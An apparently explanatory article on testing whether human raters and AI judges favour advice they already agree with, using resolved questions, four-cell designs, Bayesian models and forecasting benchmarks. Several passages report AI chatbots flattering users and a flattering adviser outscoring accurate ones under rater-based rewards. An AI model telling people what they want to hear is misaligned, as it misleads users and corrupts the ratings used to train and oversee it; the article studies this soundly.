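# Using questions with known answers to test whether raters favour advice they already agree with

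## Why known answers are needed to detect agreement bias

A person or an AI model has agreement bias if they rate advice higher for matching what they already believed, by more than the accuracy of those beliefs justifies. The bias matters most when someone has to grade advice long before events show whether it was good. This is true of policy memos and of many of the comparisons in preference data, which AI companies collect by asking people which of several responses they prefer. The companies use this data to train and compare models. Researchers can look for the bias by having people rate advice on questions with known answers. Most of the older research didn't use such questions, which led to a problem that a small example can show.

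Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter its centre. An AI model writes a memo forecasting that the charge would cut traffic there by at least a tenth within two years. Two officials score the memo out of ten. The first has long thought that such a charge would work, and gives it 8. The second expects drivers to pay the charge and keep driving in, and gives it 3. Both can defend their scores, one by citing the evidence in the memo and the other by citing what it leaves out. At least one of them has probably misjudged the memo, but the city has not introduced the charge, so nobody can check the forecast against what happened, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which is fairer.

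The officials are raters, meaning they judge how good a piece of advice is. An AI model can also be a rater, in which case it is called an automated judge. The model that wrote the memo is the adviser. Its advice is congenial to the first official, because it matches what she believed before reading it, and uncongenial to the second.

### The circularity

To show that the first official marks the memo generously because she agrees with it, a critic would have to show that it deserves less than 8. What it deserves depends largely on whether the charge would work, which the officials disagree about. A rater who gives higher marks to advice she agrees with may be biased, or her beliefs may be right and the advice may really be better. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, says that most people who accuse somebody of bias do so by comparing one judge with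 another. He points out that a discrepancy between two judges is no evidence that either is correct.

Without known answers, collecting more scores from the same rater does not help distinguish agreement bias from accurate judgement. Suppose a rater with no agreement bias gives every correct memo 8 and every incorrect memo 3. She reads a memo for each side of many yes-or-no questions, and her prior beliefs are right four times in five. The memos she agrees with are therefore correct four times in five and average 7 points (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3). Those she disagrees with are correct one time in five and average 4 (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3). A second rater cannot tell correct memos from incorrect ones, and gives 7 to those he agrees with and 4 to the rest. An observer who knows only the raters' beliefs and scores will see that both favour memos they agree with by an average of three points.

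### Two things that resemble agreement bias

Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to tell people what they already believe or want to hear. Agreement bias is a rater's tendency to favour advice they already agree with. Either can occur without the other, but they are connected because ratings give advisers an incentive to say what raters reward. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) built an economic model of news firms whose customers cannot check most reports, and so treat agreement with their own expectations as a sign of quality. In the model, firms slant their reports towards what customers already believe, even though customers want only the truth. The slant shrinks as customers become more likely to learn later what really happened.

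Agreement bias differs from the habit, known to survey researchers, of saying yes to a statement whatever its content. A rater with that habit would give high marks both to a memo forecasting that the charge will work and to one forecasting that it will fail. A rater with agreement bias gives high marks only to the memo that matches what he already believed, so anyone who knows that belief can predict which one he will favour.

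### The four cells

A resolved question is one whose answer is now known, even if it was unknown when the adviser gave the advice. The recorded correct answer, called the gold label, gives researchers an objective measure of the truth, so they can sort advice into correct and incorrect without consulting any rater's opinion. MacCoun lists this as a second way to establish bias, in which the researcher measures how far a judgement is from the true state of the thing judged. He adds that it has been fruitful in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities, but perhaps less so in social psychology, which often lacks an objective measure of the truth.

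Advice may be correct or incorrect, and the rater may already agree or disagree with it, which gives four cases. The table below shows how the two imaginary raters would score each case, one responding only to correctness and the other only to agreement.

| | Congenial advice | Uncongenial advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | accuracy-only rater 8; agreement-only rater 7 | accuracy-only rater 8; agreement-only rater 4 |
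| **Incorrect advice** | accuracy-only rater 3; agreement-only rater 7 | accuracy-only rater 3; agreement-only rater 4 |

The two raters looked identical before, but now they differ. Each row holds correctness fixed, so the difference between its two cells is the agreement gap, which is 0 points for the first rater and 3 for the second. This gap measures how much a rater marks down correct advice he disagrees with (top row) or marks up incorrect advice he agrees with (bottom row), and the two amounts may differ in real raters. Each column holds congeniality fixed and gives the accuracy effect, the difference in ratings between correct and incorrect advice, which is 5 points for the first rater and 0 for the second. Computing this effect separately for each column is useful because a rater may catch mistakes more readily in advice he disagrees with than in advice he agrees with.

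The diagonals are more revealing than they look. A high score for correct congenial advice and a low one for incorrect uncongenial advice prove very little, because a good eye and a bias would both produce them. The decisive comparison sets correct uncongenial advice against incorrect congenial advice, where a rater has to choose, in effect, between the answer that was right and the answer he expected. The arithmetic is simple. If the accuracy effect is the average over both columns and the agreement gap the average over both rows, then

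score for correct uncongenial advice − score for incorrect congenial advice = accuracy effect − agreement gap.

Subtracting the agreement gap from the accuracy effect gives 8 − 3 = 5 for the first rater and 4 − 7 = −3 for the second. A negative result means that agreement affects the rater's scores more than correctness does. A positive result does not rule out agreement bias, because a rater with an accuracy effect of 4 and an agreement gap of 2 would also have a positive result. Part of the agreement gap may not be bias, since a rater who cannot see the gold label may have good reason to rely on beliefs that have usually been right.

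On a yes-or-no question, one rater can fill only two of the four cells. If his belief is right, the congenial memo is correct and the uncongenial memo is incorrect. The decisive comparison, between an incorrect congenial memo and a correct uncongenial one, is therefore possible only on questions he gets wrong.

If the city goes ahead and traffic falls by 15%, the memo was correct, and the second official's score of 3 belongs in the cell for correct uncongenial advice. One such score is weak evidence of bias, because the memo may have reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning and deserved a 3. If he gives low scores to correct uncongenial advice across many questions, bad reasoning in the advice is a less likely explanation.

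An earlier experiment on logical reasoning used a similar layout. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009) describes this 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The arguments were valid or invalid, and their conclusions were believable or unbelievable. People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones and believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones. Validity made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. The experimenters had known answers because the rules of logic determine which arguments are valid. But a valid argument can still have a false conclusion, and advice on a policy is rarely a matter of formal deduction.

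### Experiments that could not show who was right

MacCoun credits Mahoney (1977) with the earliest rigorous experiment on biased judgement of evidence. Mahoney sent specialists in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript, all with the same method but with different results and discussion. The specialists judged the method more favourably when the results supported their own views. The manuscript also contained a small but relevant typographical mistake, included by accident, which was the only thing in the experiment with a known answer. Specialists who had received unwelcome results were significantly more likely to notice it, apparently because disagreement made them read more carefully.

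The best-known experiment is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The experimenters swapped the methods between the two findings for half the students, so that neither finding had the better method overall. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 on average and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, according to figures reproduced in *Does Counter-Attitudinal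 Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020). MacCoun quotes one supporter who praised the careful selection of states when the state comparison favoured deterrence, and another who found too many flaws in the selection when it did not.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got similar ratings. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.24 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated theirs 2.81 points higher, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original. They dispute another of the 1979 conclusions, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. The original had no control group, and when Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. A low rating for an unwelcome study therefore does not prove that the reader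 ignored it.

The ratings are solid, but their meaning is less clear. Either the death penalty deters murder or it does not, so one group favoured the study with the true finding and the other favoured the study with the false one. The first group supplied the scores for correct congenial and incorrect uncongenial advice. The second supplied the scores for incorrect congenial and correct uncongenial advice, which form the decisive comparison. Nobody knew which group was which, because the studies were invented and the real question was unresolved. Almost twenty years later, MacCoun could still list it among matters of perpetual dispute. Gentzkow and Shapiro remark that the results fit an unbiased reader, who sensibly doubts a source that contradicts well-founded expectations, just as well as they fit a reader who likes to have their views confirmed.

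Koehler came closer to the four-cell layout in 1993. In his first experiment, he gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They preferred studies that agreed with those beliefs, and more so when the beliefs were strong. His second experiment used experts who already held convictions on the subject. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he sent an invented report of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. In the main design, the report described either a good or a bad procedure, differing for example in how well it separated the sender and receiver, and either a positive or a negative result. Both groups rated reports higher when the result was the one they expected. This tendency was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference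 was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

Koehler's design separates good procedures from bad ones, but a good procedure can still yield a false result by chance. The two camps disagreed about whether telepathy exists. If it does not, every positive report reached a wrong conclusion, and the sceptics who marked such reports down were marking down incorrect findings. The sceptics' larger preference for reports they agreed with could then reflect better judgement, more bias or both.

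The most recent experiments in this line are three on everyday political arguments, published by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann in *Cognition* in 2025. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises them. Participants said how far they believed claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated short arguments about them. Good arguments offered statistics or causes, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment agreement with the argument made about three times as much difference as its quality. The second experiment varied whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating, and the order did not seem to matter. For the third, the researchers wrote pairs of self-contradictory arguments that used essentially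 the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

That last result is strong evidence that beliefs affect ratings, since so little else differed between the two versions. The threefold ratio deserves more caution, because it depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 152 participants. Ratings on a six-point quality scale differed by 1.95 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale and by 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority, a ratio of only about four to three. Deans-Browne and colleagues also concede that there is no clear criterion for calling an informal argument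 good or bad. Several of the claims they used, such as that cancel culture is bad for society, are value judgements that no later event could settle.

When the correct ratings are unknown, researchers can hide a study's result from some raters and use their scores as an impartial benchmark. In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* compares people who rated politically relevant research knowing its findings with people who rated the same research before they knew them. Partisans who knew the findings departed from the blinded scores, and their political preferences and prior beliefs each contributed independently. This shows that knowing the findings changed the scores, but not whether the change was a mistake. A surprising result is sometimes the first sign that a study went wrong, and a blinded rater cannot notice it.

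## When it is reasonable to favour advice one agrees with

A rater with no agreement bias should still give somewhat higher marks to advice she agrees with, and a simple model by Gentzkow and Shapiro shows how much higher. They built it to explain slanted news, but the part about how readers judge a newspaper applies to any rater and adviser. They cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. People who wanted only the truth could have given the same answers if they started with different beliefs about the world.

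### How an unbiased rater judges an adviser

Suppose the official who thinks the city's charge would cut traffic puts the probability at 70%. In the model, the charge either works or does not, and there are two kinds of adviser. An accurate adviser always knows the right answer, while an ordinary adviser has evidence that points to the right answer 75% of the time, whether or not the charge works. For now, assume that both kinds honestly report what their evidence indicates. The official thinks the memo is equally likely to have come from either kind.

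She can work out how often each kind would agree with her. An accurate adviser agrees whenever she is right, which she expects to be 70% of the time. An ordinary adviser agrees when both of them are right (0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525) and when both are wrong (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075), which comes to 60%. Agreement is therefore a little more likely from an accurate adviser. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives her these probabilities that the adviser is accurate:

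after agreement: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60) = 0.54

after disagreement: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43

She ends up 11 points more confident in an adviser who agrees with her, even though she only wants to know which advisers are good. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thought this very unlikely would sensibly conclude that the paper has poor information or poor judgement.

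The size of the gap depends on how sure the rater is. With a prior of 0.5 there is no gap, because she considers both answers equally likely. With a prior of 0.6 the gap is 5 points, and with a prior of 0.9 it is 31 points (0.56 after agreement, 0.25 after disagreement). Most of the 31 points are a penalty for disagreement, since an adviser who starts at 0.50 gains 6 points by agreeing and loses 25 by disagreeing. One would therefore expect even unbiased raters to show the pattern Koehler found, in which people with stronger beliefs more strongly preferred studies that agreed with them.

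The wording of the rating also matters. Suppose the same unbiased official had to state the probability that the memo's answer was right, instead of the probability that its author was an accurate adviser. Under the same assumptions, the official would give 94% after agreement and 75% after disagreement, a gap of 19 points.

Gentzkow and Shapiro noted that such reasoning could look like confirmation bias, but they did not work out when it would. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) work this out for a person who only partly believes what she is told about a source's accuracy. If she suspects that the source is less accurate than stated, she trusts it less when it contradicts a firm belief. She then discounts the report, and her firm beliefs grow firmer on average. If she suspects that the source is more accurate than stated, she overreacts to its reports, and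 her firm beliefs weaken on average. The strength of her suspicion affects the size of these shifts but not their direction.

Noor and Yang's analysis also limits when distrust of a source can justify favouring what one already believes. Two people with opposite beliefs who read the same mixed evidence can both become more convinced only if their suspicions about the source differ along with their beliefs.

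### What changes when the rater learns the answer

Suppose the city introduces the charge and the official sees what happens to traffic. If the memo was right, the probability that the adviser is accurate becomes 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.57, because an accurate adviser was certain to be right and an ordinary one had a 75% chance. This probability is the same whether or not she had agreed with the memo. If the memo was wrong, the probability falls to zero, because an accurate adviser never makes mistakes.

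In a test on resolved questions, however, the official may rate the memos without knowing which are correct. If the researcher then compares only the correct memos, the official's ratings are still 0.54 for the congenial ones and 0.43 for the uncongenial ones.

That gap is justified only if her beliefs are as accurate as she thinks. If she is 70% confident but right only 55% of the time, her ratings will show the same 11-point gap, but her accuracy justifies a gap of only about 2.5 points. The other 8.5 points are agreement bias, even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly to her beliefs.

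The case for giving correct advice equal credit, whether or not the rater agreed with it, also depends on advisers being honest. Suppose ordinary advisers tell the rater what she expects in a quarter of the cases where their evidence points the other way. They would then agree with her 70% of the time, as often as accurate advisers do, so a rater who knew this could not use agreement alone to judge whether an adviser was accurate. Once she knew the answer, a correct memo that contradicted her would raise the probability that its adviser was accurate to 0.64, while a correct memo that agreed with her would raise it to only 0.55, because ordinary advisers would seldom give correct advice that contradicted her. An unbiased rater who suspects flattery can therefore favour advice that contradicted her.

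### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

A rater who sees many answers from the same adviser can use the rate of agreement to judge how good the adviser is, even if she never learns a single outcome. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain why. Two people who are both good at finding the truth will often agree because they have both found it, while unrelated mistakes drive them apart. If the rater is right with probability r, the adviser is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

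rate of agreement = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a.

A rater who does better than chance agrees more often with more accurate advisers. A rater who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54% of questions and with a 90%-accurate adviser on 66%. Agreement is therefore a weak signal of accuracy, since a 30-point difference in accuracy changes agreement by only 12 points. A rater who is right half the time agrees equally often with every adviser, and one who is usually wrong agrees least often with the most accurate advisers.

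*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) reports that people whose decisions resembled those of others tended to be more accurate in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. Those comparisons used a whole group's decisions, but a single rater can compare advice only with her own beliefs, so her own errors matter more.

Judging advisers by how often one agrees with them fails if the rater and the adviser make the same mistakes. If an official is right 70% of the time, an adviser who reads the same newspapers and always reaches her conclusions is also right 70% of the time. Going by agreement, she would rank him above an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time.

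AI models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

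Kim and colleagues then marked the models' answers solely by whether they matched those of another model, the judge. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the judge's. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it counted right answers as wrong when the judge had got the question wrong.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

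Agreement is also poor evidence when the adviser tailors advice to the rater. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. They stated a guess, received another set of numbers from a chatbot and guessed again. Of those who received sets chosen without regard to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary version also raised participants' confidence about as much as a chatbot told to be agreeable. Examples that fit a guess are weak evidence for it if the chatbot picked them because they fit.

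Warning people about flattery may not be enough to stop it from misleading them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated an undecided user who reasoned perfectly but believed the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot always flattered, the user became at least 99% confident in a false claim in half of the simulated conversations. This still happened, though less often, when the user knew the chatbot might be flattering. The user could not tell how much of the agreement came from flattery and how much from the facts.

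### Why a justified gap still distorts rewards

Each rating in the worked example is reasonable, but using those ratings to choose or reward advisers gives a bad result. The table below shows the average rating of each of three advisers over many questions, where a rating is the probability, out of 100, that the adviser is accurate. The raters' beliefs are right 70% of the time, and they judge each answer separately and assume that advisers are honest. The third adviser always tells them what they already believe.

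| Adviser | Answers that are right | Average rating when raters do not know the outcome | Average rating when raters know the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 51 | 57 |
| Ordinary and honest | 75% | 49 | 43 |
| Flatterer | 70% | 54 | 40 |

When raters don't know the outcomes, the flatterer ranks first, despite being right least often. The accurate adviser loses 11 points whenever the truth is not what the rater expected. A company that trained an AI model on these ratings would reward it for agreeing with raters, even though every rater had acted reasonably.

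These raters also do badly on the decisive comparison described earlier. They give correct uncongenial advice 43 and incorrect congenial advice 54, a difference of −11, so their scores look like those of a rater who responds only to agreement. This is partly because the model reduces advice to a yes or no. A real memo contains evidence and reasoning, which a good rater can use to tell correct advice from incorrect. The less she can learn from the memo, the more her rating has to depend on what she already believed.

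People do respond to such incentives. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) told senders the true answer to a political question and let them send another person either that answer or a false one. The recipients rated how likely the message was to be true. When senders' pay depended on these ratings, false messages became 7.3 percentage points more common, or about a third. The increase came from cases where the false answer suited the recipient's political party. Recipients rated messages from these senders as no less truthful than messages from senders whose pay didn't depend on the ratings.

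### Three ways to separate bias from good judgement

An unbiased rater may show an agreement gap, so a researcher needs to know how large that gap would be. Its size depends on what the rater knows when she gives her rating. In two designs, she rates ordinary advice, either without knowing the outcome or after learning it. In the third, from *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024), she receives only a message that the answer to a numerical question is above or below her median, which is the number she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below.

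| Design | Gap for correct advice from an unbiased rater | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden | 11 points in the worked example | The researcher has to estimate how much of the gap is justified |
| Outcome revealed | None, if she thinks advisers are honest | She may just mark advice by whether it came true |
| Message about her own median | None | Neither message fits her beliefs better than the other |

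Hiding the outcome comes closest to real evaluation, but it means the researcher cannot infer bias directly from the gap in ratings. The researcher also has to measure how sure each rater was and how often she was right, and consider what she believed about the advisers.

Revealing the outcome gives a simpler benchmark but changes the task, because a rater who can see that a forecast came true has little need to judge its reasoning. She may give fair marks to an opponent who has turned out to be right and still mark the same person down when the outcome is unknown. A gap of zero does not fully prove fairness either, because a rater who suspects flattery should give extra credit for correct advice that goes against her views.

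Thaler's design keeps the outcome hidden and still has a benchmark of zero, because it makes the message useless as evidence about its source, whatever the rater believed beforehand. But this also means that neither message matches the rater's prior belief. They can still differ in how welcome they are, for example to supporters of a political party. The design therefore measures motivated reasoning, the habit of drawing inferences that favour conclusions one would like to be true. This may be a cause of agreement bias, but a rater can also cling to a belief she has no wish to hold.

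### Thaler's experiment

One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median guess, then saw a message saying the answer was greater or less than that guess. The message came from either True News, a source that was always right, or Fake News, a source that was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to state the probability that it came from True News. More accurate guesses and probabilities improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

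Someone who has given her true median thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is greater than it. She therefore expects True News to send "greater" half the time. She expects the same of Fake News, which sends "greater" when the answer is less. The message is equally likely from either source, so she should trust it as much as she would have trusted the opposite message. This holds even for people who generally hold too firmly to their beliefs or react too weakly to evidence, because the message carries no evidence about which source sent it.

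Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and kept 987 participants who passed checks on attention and understanding. The main analysis covered the 897 who preferred one of the two main US parties. On political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6). The gap was larger among stronger partisans and was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. This suggests that people believed welcome messages too readily and doubted unwelcome ones too much.

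Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones on political topics, but not on neutral topics. This makes sense because a false message always reinforces the error in a person's guess. For example, the correct murder rate for 2016 was 53 per million. Someone who guessed 60 would hear from Fake News that the answer was greater than 60 and from True News that it was less. If wishful thinking had pushed the guess too high, the same wish would make the false message more attractive.

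A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants who passed similar checks. The gap was 7.1 points on the political questions that kept their original wording and 3.5 points on the others, which included new topics and reworded questions. Both gaps differ clearly from zero, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the questions. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a significant effect on their own. Later work has extended the approach beyond politics. According to *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), Avtar and Ballyk found that when people received information about themselves, their beliefs about its source shifted in a flattering direction.

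The benchmark of zero requires people to report their true medians. Suppose a Republican's guess on the murder question is slightly below her true median, so that she thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is greater. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely, she should give "greater" a 54.5% chance of being true and "less" a 45.5% chance, a gap of 9 points without any motivated reasoning. Such errors could explain the main result only if both Democrats and Republicans, on average, gave guesses that were less favourable to their own party than their true medians.

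Thaler considers whether this happens because people guess hastily, then think again when they see the message and move towards their party's view. He found that they spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which is only indirect evidence against the idea. The evidence against two other explanations is stronger. Some people may have reported an average instead of a median, which could matter if their beliefs were lopsided, but the results were similar when the guess lay exactly midway between a person's upper and lower bounds. Participants might also have misreported their guesses to make the messages easier to judge, but they did not know about the messages when they made their first guess, and their scores in that round were similar to their later ones.

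Another possibility is that participants thought Fake News was biased against their party rather than always wrong. If so, they should have moved their guesses further after a welcome message than after an unwelcome one they trusted equally. Thaler found no such difference, though the data could not rule out that some people had misunderstood Fake News in this way. Participants who could guess again were also more likely to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one, which suggests that they believed their ratings of the messages and were not just expressing support for their party.

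Like medians, the order in which people receive information can provide a benchmark of zero, because it should make no difference to an unbiased reasoner's final beliefs. Little and Nunnari (2025) use this benchmark in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varying which party's endorsements of ballot propositions people see and when they see them. If an endorsement changes how someone wants to read the other information, when they see it may affect what they end up believing.

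## Choosing forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, such as whether the city's charge will cut traffic, and is called resolved once the answer is known. Forecasting tournaments have produced hundreds of thousands of written forecasts, but many of their questions would test agreement bias poorly.

### What makes a question usable

A usable question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. "Will the charge reduce traffic?" has none, so the two officials could look at the same traffic counts two years later and still disagree. A better version is "Will the city transport department's published count of vehicles entering the centre on weekdays be at least 10% lower in March 2029 than in March 2027?" This specifies the measure, the dates and the source of the figures.

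Real forecasting questions often have stricter criteria. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question about whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. For the answer to be yes, representatives of all six governments had to meet at the same time, at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks. Without that rule, people would have argued about whether a meeting of five governments counted.

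A question is of little use if nearly all raters expect the same answer. The decisive comparison needs raters whose beliefs were wrong, so if 95 of 100 raters expect the right answer, only five can contribute. Raters also need to have a belief about the answer. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, complain that popular sets of forecasting questions include chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, on which few people have views. For their own set, they chose questions about politics, economics and AI from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

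Finally, the adviser must have recorded the advice before the outcome, because hindsight would shape anything written later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is one public archive of such advice, with probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies. Its status labels use the date when the forecasting platform Metaculus recorded each answer, which can be later than the event. Advice written between those two dates may already reflect the answer, so researchers should check when the event happened.

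### Why one outcome is a weak label

Advisers often give probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence of which probability was better. Suppose the true chance that the charge will work is 70%, and one adviser says 70% while another says 30%. Three times in ten, the charge will fail and the adviser who said 30% will look right.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the charge works, the 70% forecast scores 0.09 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. If it fails, the scores swap. The expected scores are therefore

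70% forecast: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

30% forecast: 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37

In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, 0.21 here, comes from luck that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, which is 0 for one adviser and 0.16 for the other.

That penalty only shows up reliably over many questions. On five questions like this one, the better adviser has the lower total score 84% of the time, and it takes 15 questions to reach 95%. Advisers whose forecasts are closer together are much harder to tell apart. If the second adviser had said 60%, the expected scores would be 0.21 and 0.22, and a researcher would need about 230 questions for the better adviser to have the lower total 95% of the time.

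The questions must also have separate outcomes. Alur and colleagues turned 322 markets into 1,610 questions by asking about each market at five dates, but the five questions about each market share one outcome, so they carry much less information than five unrelated questions.

Labels are more reliable when the true chance of the event is close to 0 or 100%. At 95%, the outcome favours the worse of two opposing advisers only one time in 20. When it does, the effect on the results is much like that of label error, which distorts the computed agreement gap. Raters seldom disagree about questions with a chance near 0 or 100%, however, so the best candidates are those on which raters were split even though a good aggregate forecast, such as a market price, was far from 50%.

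### The forecaster's dilemma

Picking famous surprises would make sensible raters look foolish, though a researcher may be drawn to them because the decisive comparison depends on questions that raters got wrong. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues described the underlying problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster does best by always predicting one.

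*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that the problem remains even when the evaluator keeps every forecast but groups them by outcome. In its example, a supermarket forecasts average daily sales for thousands of items. Every forecast is above zero, so every item that sold nothing looks over-forecast, even if the forecasts as a whole were as good as they could be. The best-selling items tend to look under-forecast, because they include many that sold unusually well that day by chance.

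The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated adviser, whose forecasts match how often events happen, gives 100 events a 70% chance and another 100 a 30% chance.

| | Happened | Did not happen | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 70% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Forecast of 30% | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Average forecast | 58% | 42% | |

The forecasts are perfect when read along the rows, but the adviser seems timid when they are read down the columns, having given an average probability of only 58% to events that happened and 42% to events that did not.

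The four-cell layout also sorts advice by outcome, which can make a well-calibrated rater look biased. Suppose a rater's beliefs are right 70% of the time, and she scores each memo by the probability that it is right. She gives 70 to memos that agree with her and 30 to memos that disagree. On the questions she got wrong, she gave 70 to the incorrect memo and 30 to the correct one, which looks like severe bias. But across all the questions, 70% of the memos she scored at 70 were right.

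Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast and then check what happened. For raters, this means grouping memos by the score they received. If, among the memos a rater scored at 70, 60% of the congenial ones and 80% of the uncongenial ones were right, she was too generous to the advice she agreed with. The groups have to be wide enough to hold plenty of memos but narrow enough that the forecasts or scores within them are similar.

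It helps to fix the list of questions, or a rule for choosing them, before looking at any outcomes, and then to score every question, including those with unsurprising outcomes. A researcher can safely choose questions because raters disagreed about them, as long as the researcher measures the disagreement without regard to the outcomes.

Another remedy is to judge advice against a strong aggregate forecast, such as a market price. If the market price was 70% when both advisers wrote, the adviser who said 70% gets the credit even if the charge then fails. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 unresolved questions, measuring how far their AI system's forecasts were from market prices. Such prices are hard to beat. According to *The copier line*, a critique of the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably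 did better.

Market prices miss some information. On the set of questions that Alur and colleagues built, the market price had a Brier score of 0.111, and a weighted average of the price and their system's forecasts scored 0.106 (lower is better). An aggregate such as a market price is also made of other people's beliefs, so a test for agreement bias that relies on it alone brings back some of the circularity that known answers are meant to remove. It is better used to check the outcomes than to replace them.

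Karvetski and colleagues subtracted the forecaster's Brier score on a question from the Brier score of the median of the 11 previous forecasts. This prevents a forecaster from looking good merely for choosing easy questions, although the result still depends partly on luck.

### Answer leakage

Leakage occurs when a rater or an adviser has access to the answer to a question that is supposed to be open. A person may remember the answer from the news, and an AI model may have been trained on text that contains it or may find it by searching the web.

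An adviser that had access to the answer looks more skilful than it was. If the rater has also learned the outcome, the researcher may wrongly believe it was hidden from her, and she may appear fairer than she would be on an open question.

Alur and colleagues measured leakage in their system, AIA Forecaster, in which several AI agents search the news and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. To test it on past events, they set the search service to exclude anything published after a chosen date. Later information often got through because web pages change after publication. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a cut-off of July 2024, returned the company's share price for July 2025 from a live display on the page. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned a current Wikipedia article that included his later results.

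They had another AI model flag search results that revealed later information, and then checked 502 results by hand. The model had correctly flagged 16 leaks, missed nine, and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. They applied those error rates to a set of 4,411 results and estimated that about 1.65% contained leaks.

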